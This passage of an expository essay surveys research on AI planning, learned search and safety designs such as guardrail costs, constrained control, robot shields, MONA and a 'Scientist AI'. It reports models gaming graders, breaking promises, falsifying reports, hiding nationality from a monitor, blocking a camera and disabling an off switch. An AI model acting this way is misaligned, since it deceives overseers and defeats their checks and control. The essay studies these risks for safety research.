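That is about 10 per cent at $N = 10$ and 63 per cent at $N = 100$, or roughly 38 and 254 tasks. The planner without the script in its model should stay near 1 per cent. If the first text scorer's rate rose just as steeply, the amount of search would matter more than the argument based on what is scored implies.

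The second text scorer would be the most informative because it makes no explicit forecast but may have learned that plans that disable the script keep websites running. If its rate also rose with $N$, removing the world model would not be enough to remove the risk.

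## Choices shaped by consequences without a visible search

The company with three draft emails could drop both of its scoring programs and train the language model on results instead. It would send the model's emails, count the customers who stay, and adjust the model to write the more successful emails more often. After training, the model would write one email per customer. No program would compare drafts or forecast cancellations, but the wording would still depend on how earlier emails affected customers.

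Suppose the model at first writes drafts A, B and C equally often, and that 88, 91 and 95 out of 100 customers stay after reading them. Each round of training multiplies a draft's probability by the number of customers who stay, then rescales the three probabilities to add up to 1. After $n$ rounds, the probability of draft C, which hides the cancel link, is

$$\frac{95^n}{88^n + 91^n + 95^n}$$

This rises from 33 per cent at the start to 88 per cent after 50 rounds and 99 per cent after 100. The test for mixed systems can't detect the problem, because the drafts were compared during training and the finished model has no forecast for a tester to replace.

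### Direct and amortised optimisation

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge gives names to the two ways of getting a good answer. A direct optimiser works out the best answer to each problem when the problem arrives, as Monte Carlo tree search does. An amortised optimiser learns from many solved problems, then maps a new problem straight to an answer. Training is expensive, but each later answer is cheap, so the cost is spread over many uses. In symbols, the two are

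$$\text{direct: } a = \arg\max_{a'} U(x, a') \qquad \text{amortised: } a = f_{\theta}(x), \quad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta'} \sum_i L\big(f_{\theta'}(x_i), a_i\big)$$

Here $x$ is the new problem, $a$ is the answer and $U$ is the score. The pairs $(x_i, a_i)$ are the solved problems, $f_\theta$ is a network with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ measures how far the network's answers are from the known ones. In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the answers, so the training program uses rewards to estimate which actions were good. The rewards change the network during training, but the finished network does not use them.

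Millidge thinks amortised systems are probably much safer than systems that search. With enough computing time, a tree search can find behaviour unlike anything it has done before, and in chess it needs only the rules to do this. An amortised system depends on its training data and how well it generalises from them. For example, if a perfect text predictor were asked for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment, it would write what people today might guess such a book contains.

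More computation makes an amortised system fit its data better. If those data make dangerous actions unlikely, a better fit should make the system safer. Millidge also expects improvement to follow smooth trends, so developers could predict much of a system's behaviour before releasing it. They could influence that behaviour by choosing the data, whereas with a direct optimiser he thinks they control only the reward function.

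The email model doesn't meet the condition about data. Its training favours whatever kept customers, so the better the model fits, the more often it hides the link. Millidge's argument is strongest for a network that copies examples people have chosen, and weaker for one trained on its own attempts, ranked by their results.

He cautioned that for some problems, the best way to learn the mapping may be to learn a search, which would put a direct optimiser inside a system that looks amortised from outside. He was unsure how likely this was. The networks of the time passed information through a fixed number of layers, with no loops or branching, and he thought this made a powerful inner search difficult. He thought language models could still spread a search over many passes, because they take their own earlier output as input.

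### Look-ahead in a chess network

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's policy network played Atari games well with almost no search. The network could have learned either which moves tend to work or how to look ahead. Researchers can't tell which from its scores, so they have to examine what happens inside such a network.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally uses tree search. They removed the search, leaving a 15-layer network that picks a move in one pass. On its own, the network reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not.

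For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position, then copied the network's internal activity from the altered position into its run on the original, one board square at a time. In a late layer, copying the activity on the square where the player's second move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 per cent. The altered square and the square where the first move lands also had large effects, as expected. Among the remaining 61 squares, the most influential had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent. A small classifier could also predict the player's second move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy.

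Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed to require look-ahead, so they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but this behavior varies greatly from one position to another.

A network can also find the right move internally and play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out Leela's top-ranked move after each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the solution first but the final output did not. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. About 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers pushed the network's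 activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

Learned caution can therefore override an inner search. This might be reassuring if the system planned something harmful, but it also means we can't predict what a network will do just by finding a planner inside it.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Leela's policy network learned by imitating the choices of a tree search. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that instead learned from rewards alone. It plays Sokoban, in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has no separate world model and no search program. Its network keeps a memory between moves and updates it three times before each move.

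Bush and colleagues would call this planning only if the agent formed plans, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and acted on them. They trained a simple classifier to read from the network's memory, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the agent replaced some when they turned out to be blocked.

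To test whether these plans controlled behaviour, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk. They then altered the agent's memory so that it represented the short route as unused and the long route as the start of the plan. When they changed the last layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random changes of similar size. In 200 other levels, they tried to make the agent push a box along the longer route, which worked 80.6 per cent of the time, against 4.1 per cent for random changes. Changes to the first layer were less effective, at 56.2 against 31.5 per cent.

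When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate. During training, waiting began to help the agent solve more levels at about the same time as its plans became decodable.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network of this type. Some of the network's connections encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a world model. Others extend a path step by step and, when the path meets an obstacle, erase its last few steps so that another path can form.

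These results confirm Millidge's caveat on a small scale. The Sokoban network has the loops that he thought most networks lacked, but Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without loops. Like an ordinary chess program, the networks for both games are harmless because their learned plans concern only boxes or pieces.

### Plans in language models

Language models represent a much larger world, but the evidence that they plan within a single pass is weaker. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) looks for internal representations of a future word that both cause the model to write that word and shape the text before it. In Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, a representation of "accountant" can make the model write "an" instead of "a" beforehand. Larger models did this better, but even they seldom planned far ahead when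 completing rhyming couplets.

Two theoretical and experimental results help to show where the limit comes from. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), a network with $k$ layers can search a graph with a look-ahead of

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps, and suitable worked examples can teach it to do so. With eight layers, that is 33 steps. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested what networks learn when training rewards only the right answer. A small network learned to look up to three steps ahead, and going from an eight-layer network to GPT-4o added only two. The two studies use different tasks, but together they suggest that the training signal is a tighter limit than the number of layers.

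The limit applies to one pass. A reasoning model writes thousands of words before it answers and can keep a plan in that text, which is the second route Millidge described.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared what a reasoning model did with what the researchers could read from its internal activity. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to navigate mazes to a goal square. It chose a best possible move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. It also picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of trials on a version with no door.

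A classifier recovered a map of the maze from the model's activity, with about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correct. Depending on grid size, between 42 and 74 per cent of the model's poor moves would have been good if the decoded map had been accurate. In those cases the model may have been pursuing the right goal with an inaccurate map of the maze.

The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next moves from its activity just before and just after it reasoned in writing. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the decoder predicted every move correctly.

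| Moves predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 54% | 25% |
| 4 | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

Reasoning made the next move easier to decode and later moves harder. Arghal and colleagues note that they have not shown that the map or the plan causes the model's behaviour. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) treats the distinction between information that can be decoded and information that affects behaviour as the main one in such research, since a classifier may find information that the model never uses. The Sokoban experiments are stronger evidence because altering the decoded plan changed what the agent did.

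### A theorem about general agents

All these methods require access to a network's internals and a guess about what to look for. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that any agent that behaves well enough must have knowledge of consequences, however it works inside.

The theorem makes several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state, always makes the same choice in the same situation, and accepts a goal as input. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability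 $P$, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the robot example, the wet floor causes a slip with probability 0.2. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the robot can handle goals with 51 sub-goals, an observer can estimate this probability from its choices to within about 0.08. With 501 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.03.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, someone could ask the robot to cross the floor 50 times and to commit, with its first action, to slipping either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. A perfect agent switches to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches 10, because that result then becomes more likely. Ten slips in 50 crossings gives an estimated slip probability of 0.2.

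The result depends on long-term goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for goals it must reach in its next step without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

In a test of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals. This breaks the theorem's main assumption, but the estimated probabilities were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when agents are good at only some goals, several different world models can fit the same behaviour.

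As Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem proves that a world model is encoded in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses one to plan. The theorem still matters to developers who hope to make a system safe by leaving out the world model, because a system that can reliably achieve many long-term goals has learned how its actions change the world even if no one built a world model into it. The email model is too narrow for the theorem to apply. It has one goal and sends one message, so it only needs to learn which wording worked.

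### Language models trained on results

Developers now train many language models partly on the results of the models' work. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader checks the result (for instance, by running tests on a program), and training makes successful attempts more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. Its behavior looks the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

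Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one behaviour and OpenAI's leaders the opposite. For another copy, the preferences were reversed. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy shows the behaviour and $R_2$ is how often the second does, the measure is

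$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1 - R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1 - R_2}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model agrees with the grader. The experiment resembles the test for mixed systems, except that the researchers change what the model believes about the result of an action instead of replacing a forecast. They can therefore test a system that has no separate forecast.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

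| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify reports, and in harmless choices of programming style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. In the programming-style tasks, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. The influence of those three relative to one another changed little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

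The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The consequence also came soon, because a grader gives its verdict when the task ends. The study shows that training on results can make a model prioritize the verdict over honesty, but not that the model plans for the distant future.

Some of the model's reasoning was visible. In one transcript, the late version considers reporting honestly that it cannot finish, predicts that the tests would then fail, and decides to make the promise and break it. This is a small plan over predicted world states, written out in words with no search program around it. In other cases, no such reasoning was visible. On tasks designed to reveal the behaviour, the early and late versions acted to please a grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts but reasoned about one in only 30 to 32 per cent.

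Højmark and colleagues also describe a test of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by the evaluation group METR. In its intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. OpenAI has published incidents in which its agents took actions nobody had authorised. As far as is publicly known, those agents have no separate planner that scores predicted states, so lacking one did not prevent harm. The incidents alone can't show whether the cause was planning inside the model, a habit learned in training or a misunderstood instruction.

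### Imitation and consequences

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes estimates that about 99 per cent of a current language model's ability comes from imitating people. He gives a partly invented example of a difficult proof, which an untrained network would produce with probability $10^{-50}$. The probability rises to 0.1 per cent after the model has learned to predict human text, 1 per cent after training on feedback from people or AI, and 30 per cent after training on answers that a program can check.

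Measured in bits, where each bit doubles the probability, imitation and later training contribute

$$\log_2 \frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-50}} \approx 156 \qquad \log_2 \frac{0.3}{0.001} \approx 8$$

On these numbers, imitation supplies 95 per cent of the total, slightly less than Byrnes's estimate. But eight bits can matter a great deal for safety. If a model that had only learned to imitate would cheat on a test once in 1,000 attempts, the same 300-fold increase would raise that rate to 30 per cent.

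Byrnes also expects training on checked results to make models more dangerous. Imitation mostly produces sincere good behaviour, because people who write kindly usually aren't scheming. Training on feedback rewards sincere and strategic good behaviour equally, so it leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Training on results rewards success by any means, which shifts the ratio towards scheming. The o3 results fit this prediction, but they came from a training run without safety training, which might have counteracted the effect.

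Byrnes extends the argument to superintelligence in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). An AI that invents a new science needs a way to find the right actions among countless useless ones, and Byrnes knows of only two that work in practice. It can imitate people, which also brings some of their restraint, or it can search for actions that lead to a desired future. He counts both reinforcement learning and explicit planning as the second method, and expects either to produce a ruthless AI unless its designers find a way to prevent this. He thinks imitation can't go far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligence would have to use the second method.

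To support this, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To develop new sciences as humanity did, they would have to keep good ideas and discard bad ones. He argues that they could do this only by selecting what works, and that this selection would eventually outweigh everything they had learned from people.

Several readers disagreed. One thought that a good enough imitation of people would include how they learn and invent, along with their social instincts. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate a student before and after a month of studying a subject, but it can't learn the process of studying well enough to create a new field.

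Another reader doubted that imitation and the pursuit of a goal are the only two sources of competence, since people also learn from observations that surprise them. He thought developers could keep training an AI's character as it learned, and that the AI could check new lessons against its existing values. He put the chance of a good result above 50 per cent. Byrnes answered that learning without human data needs some objective standard to stay on course, and that the AI would end up maximising that standard.

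Both sides of this disagreement can cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. Claude contributed ideas that went beyond existing mathematics, although an expert guided it and the work was far narrower than inventing whole sciences. Supporters of imitation can argue that it reaches further than Byrnes thought, while Byrnes can argue that training on results had already taken the model past imitation.

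Even on Byrnes's account, much depends on which results the training rewards. He is content for ruthless optimisers to play chess or design chips. A model rewarded for valid proofs and a model rewarded for a company's revenue both learn from consequences, but gaining influence over people helps only the second earn its reward. That difference remains even if the finished system runs without a planner, so a developer has to examine the training score as well as any score the system uses at run time.

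## Limits and constraints on each kind of search

A developer can find the email model's preference for hiding the cancel link only by watching the model's output or studying its network, because nobody wrote that preference down. A world-state planner keeps its goal and its forecasts in separate parts, so a developer can read the goal, compare the forecasts with what happens, and add a rule against certain outcomes before the planner acts. Some researchers therefore consider planning the safer design and worry more about systems that act without forecasting.

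### LeCun's proposal

The best-known supporter of this view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now chairs AMI Labs. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him saying that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk calling for systems that are safe "by design not by fine-tuning".

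The slides of LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, show the design he prefers. A world model predicts the states that a sequence of actions would produce. A task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal, and guardrail costs apply to the predicted states along the way. One way to write this is

$$\arg\min_{a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}} \; C_{\text{task}}(\hat{s}_H) + \sum_{t=1}^{H} \sum_{j} G_j(\hat{s}_t)$$

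Here $\hat{s}_t$ is the predicted state at step $t$, and each $G_j$ is one guardrail. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*, LeCun's examples include "Don't run people over" and a rule against swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He also lists two much broader guardrails, subservience to humans and empathy.

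The design has an advantage over training a model to behave well. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says developers can fine-tune a language model for common questions but will always miss a long tail of others. A guardrail cost applies to every plan, including plans for tasks nobody foresaw, and a developer can add one without retraining the world model.

LeCun's choice of world model makes inspection harder, however. He advises against models that generate video and wants models that predict abstract features, which people can't read directly. A guardrail against running people over works only if the features record where people are and the guardrail detects people from those features.

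### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes examined an earlier version of the design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). In that version, a fixed "intrinsic cost" module measures the agent's discomfort, and the agent tries to keep the total low over the long run. LeCun suggested the module could cover hunger, pain, curiosity, and social drives such as enjoying human company and disliking human pain.

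Byrnes argues that the first three drives would work against human control. A robot that dislikes a low battery, and predicts that people might not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. Deleting these drives would not be enough, because many useful goals create similar incentives. An AI may also need curiosity to learn at all.

He doubts that the social drives would work either. Suppose workers label video frames by whether people nearby are happy, in pain or praising the robot, and a network learns to predict the labels. If the robot strapped people into beds and gave them endless heroin, they might thank it repeatedly, and the network could give the scene the highest score. A planner would also search for such mistakes. The network has to score scenes unlike any in its training data, and a second network has to estimate the long-run cost of untried plans. Errors in either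 network can lead the planner to rate a bad plan highly.

Byrnes allows that the problem may be solvable, since most people have some kindness built in. He thinks nobody yet knows what to write in the cost module, and researchers should find out before they build the rest. A reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, notes that people also mistake flawed plans for brilliant ones. It recommends relying on scientific theories rather than intuitive guesses, and continually realigning agents with those theories.

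In October 2026, LeCun told a meeting in Seoul that recent security incidents involving AI agents had mainly exposed weak safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risk, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), in *图灵奖得主杨立昆*. His claim is most plausible for guardrails that engineers can define and test, such as keeping a knife away from people. Byrnes's objections are strongest for empathy and subservience, because nobody has defined them precisely enough to program.

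### Constrained model-predictive control

A cost only makes a bad outcome less attractive. Constrained model-predictive control (constrained MPC) sets a limit on harm and maximises reward among the plans that respect it:

$$\arg\max_{a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \gamma^i R(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i})\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} C(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i})\right] \le d$$

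$R$ is the reward for a step, $C$ is the harm it does, and $d$ is the limit. If $C$ is 1 for the first collision and 0 otherwise, the second sum is the predicted probability of a collision, and $d = 0.01$ allows a risk of 1 per cent. The limit applies to each plan separately. A robot that makes 100 independent trips, each with a 1 per cent risk, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one collision.

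The delivery robot that gained by disabling its off switch shows how a limit differs from a penalty. If $C$ is 1 for disabling the switch and $d$ is 0, the robot leaves the switch alone, and its expected deliveries over a day are 8.3 parcels instead of 20.7.

A planner that deducts 100 parcels for disabling the switch also leaves it alone over a day. But without disabling it, the robot can never expect more than 9 parcels, however far ahead it plans, while disabling it adds 0.9 parcels for every further hour. At a horizon of 123 hours, disabling the switch scores

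$$0.9 \times 122 - 100 = 9.8$$

and the planner chooses it. A larger penalty only moves this point further into the future.

A limit also depends on accurate forecasts. If the probability of a slip is limited to 0.1, the robot whose model put the wet floor's risk at 0.05 when it was really 0.2 would still take the wet route. It would run twice the permitted risk, even though every forecast was within the limit.

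More search can make this worse, since planners favour errors that raise a plan's score. If a planner considers 100 dangerous plans and the model misses the danger in each with probability 0.02, independently of the others, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

If dangerous plans also tend to earn more reward, one of them will often win.

A model can also leave out a hazard. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, describe a car turning left across traffic where a parked vehicle may hide a pedestrian. The most likely future has no pedestrian, but whether the car accelerates should depend on the less likely future that has one. If the model does not represent the hidden area, adjusting its probabilities cannot add the missing hazard. They want a planner to check whether its evidence is good enough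 to act on, and to wait or look again if it isn't.

### Safety checks on robots

One solution is to enforce safety limits outside the learned model. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a learned world model to rank 16 candidate movements by predicted progress and risk over two seconds. A separate program, the shield, then rejects any movement that fails one of eight fixed checks, regardless of the world model's confidence. The checks include whether the robot's path is clear and whether it could still stop in time. If every movement fails, the robot stops, backs up, plans again or calls a person.

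They tested the parts on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with 600 attempts for each version:

| Version | Tasks completed | Attempts with a collision | Attempts where the robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposed movement, no checks | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% |

The shield prevented more collisions than the learned ranking did, but the robot got stuck more often. Adding the ranking to the shield raised completion by seven points, which chance would not easily explain. The combination's three-point gain over ranking alone could be due to chance. Zhong and colleagues work for a robotics company and did not test the system on a real robot.

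Some collisions still occurred with the shield. The shield relies on a hand-written model of the robot and a map of its surroundings. It can miss a transparent obstacle, a heavy load that lengthens the stopping distance, or a person who steps into the robot's path after the check. The system guarantees only that each movement passes the checks.

Other safety filters learn inside the world model, so its errors directly affect the robot's actions. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) studied filters that use a value function $V$ to estimate how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The filter allows an action if the predicted next state has a high enough value. Otherwise, a backup policy takes over. If the world model wrongly predicts a harmless result, the value is too high and the backup starts too late.

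Their version compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. Recent errors set a radius $q$, and the filter uses the worst value within that distance of the next prediction $\hat{z}$:

$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert \le q} V(z)$$

In a simulated driving test, a slippery patch made a car move 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. An existing filter measured disagreement among several predictors, but they all made similar errors, so the filter did not become more cautious and the car crashed. A new filter responded to the growing gap between prediction and observation and steered the car away.

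Cao and Bansal compared one new and three older filters on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed 60 successful and 60 failed throws with each filter, for a total of 480 runs. In a third of the runs, the world model received camera images that were ten control steps old, or about two thirds of a second. In those runs, the new filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best of the older ones.

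The new filter can react only after an error appears, which may be too late for a sudden hazard. Its theorem covers prediction errors rather than accidents. With the settings used for the real arm, the theorem guarantees that in at least 75 per cent of runs, errors exceed the chosen radius on at most 45 per cent of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. It also assumes that new runs resemble those used to set up the filter, which the filter's own interventions can make untrue.

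### Safe plans from 23 language models

Language models often plan for robots without any of these checks. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on 1,044 difficult tasks from a set of 12,279. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal, but putting it in a closed drawer also keeps it away from the child.

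Each task included a formal description of the available actions and the situation. The models did not see the rules that defined danger, so they had to infer them. A program then checked whether each plan reached the goal and whether any action triggered a danger.

Five models reached the goal in more than 90 per cent of tasks. Among their successful plans, the safe share ranged from 48.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81.4 per cent for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best planner, failed to find a workable plan in only 0.4 per cent of tasks but wrote dangerous plans in more than 28 per cent.

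Zhang and colleagues found that the share of tasks a model completes safely is close to a product:

$$S \approx F \times A$$

Across 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of plans that reach the goal ($F$) by 26.8 percentage points. It raised the share that avoid danger, whether or not they reach the goal ($A$), by only 4.5 points. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

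The tested models came out in 2025 or earlier, and three proprietary reasoning models avoided danger much more often than the rest, so the weak trend with model size may not hold for newer systems. The study still shows that finding a workable plan and recognising its dangers are separate abilities.

It gives LeCun partial support. If the danger rules were written into the task, a conventional planner could reject every plan that breaks one. But someone would first have to anticipate dangers like the child and the knife. Social dangers, such as invading privacy or interrupting a church service, made up 18.4 per cent of the tasks that models most often handled safely and 40 per cent of those they least often handled safely. Engineers would probably also find many of these dangers harder to write as rules.

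### Restricted answers and formal checkers

A developer can limit an output search by allowing fewer answers. If a program may answer only yes or no, even a search for the most manipulative answer has just two candidates. Ten yes-or-no answers allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{940}$ different texts of 200 tokens.

The restriction also limits what the program can do. A doctor can ask whether a drug is safe but can't get a new treatment plan in one word. The program has more chances to mislead someone who asks hundreds of questions, and even a single "yes" can do harm if it opens a valve. The format also doesn't restrict the search for the answer, so a model that is allowed to run tools can still do damage before it replies. This is why proof systems keep such models in sealed containers.

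A formal checker allows long answers but rejects those that break its rules. In mathematics these are the rules of logic, while a checker for robot plans also needs a description of the robot's world. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses such a checker while a language model is still reasoning. When the model writes a word such as "wait", the software prompts it for the plan so far and checks that plan. If the plan is valid, the search ends, so later reasoning can't spoil it. If the plan is safe but incomplete, the model continues. If the plan breaks a rule, the software reports the failed step to the model, and repeated failures trigger a new plan.

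This checker computes how each action changes the robot's world, so the system is a small world-state planner even though its candidates are texts. Xu and colleagues guarantee validity only relative to the description they supply. The checker can confirm that the robot opens the drawer before putting the knife inside, but it flags a knife on the table only if someone has written a rule against it.

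### MONA

The score for a single step of a solution can reflect later results, depending on how the scorer was trained. Snell and colleagues' step scores did, because their scorer learned from how often completed solutions were correct.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that excludes such results. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action $a_i$ for its immediate reward and for the rewards that follow:

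$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

MONA replaces the second part with an overseer's judgement of the action:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer may think far ahead but must judge the action before seeing its effects. Under MONA, the overseer would judge each subscription email before the company sent it, and training would not use the number of customers who stayed. The model would learn to hide the cancel link only if the overseer approved of hiding it.

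#### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues looked for reward hacking over several steps, in which an early action helps a later one earn an undeserved reward. In their first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. The tests were rewarded for being correct, not for how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its programs could easily pass. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

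In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant, whom the data marked for rejection, than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality made its decisions much less accurate. The same change did not affect the model trained with MONA, which reached about the best score possible without using nationality.

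In the third experiment, an agent in a simple grid world earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block its view with one box and then push both in. The point for the second box offset the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. Agents trained over long horizons learned to block the camera, while MONA's agent, trained to optimize only one step ahead, did not.

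These tests are small, and the researchers designed them to make cheating possible. But they isolate the cause, because in the two language-model experiments both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards could influence earlier actions.

#### When outcomes return

In another loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and approval was based on a score of the copy's decision. The model again learned to hide signals of nationality in its summaries, because the frozen copy used them. Training one step at a time did not prevent this when approval depended on the outcome.

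MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected result. The model could also mislead the overseer, since approval is part of its reward. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step small enough for an overseer to judge accurately.

MONA limits performance because the system learns only strategies whose steps look good to the overseer, so it may miss good ones that nobody understands. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake. A system trained with MONA would probably not find such a move. The method can still produce superhuman performance, partly because judging a step may be easier than thinking of it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, but they want to understand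 it before far more capable systems arrive.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals. It would explain observations and answer questions but not pursue outcomes in the world. One part generates theories that fit the data, and another uses them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Both keep track of uncertainty, so the system should not commit to one theory when others fit the data equally well.

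They also suggest using it as a guardrail for an AI agent. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed action does harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit $\varepsilon$. Averaging over theories $T$ that fit the data $D$ gives

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, T) \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the risk of an action under them is 0.1, 1 and 90 per cent respectively. The weighted average risk is about 2 per cent, so a limit of 1 per cent blocks the action even though it is safe under the most likely theory. Constrained MPC with that theory as its only model would have allowed it.

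Averaging over theories doesn't help if every theory leaves out the hazard. Listing every plausible theory of the real world is also impossible, so a neural network would have to approximate the average. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail allows may find those whose harm the network underestimates.

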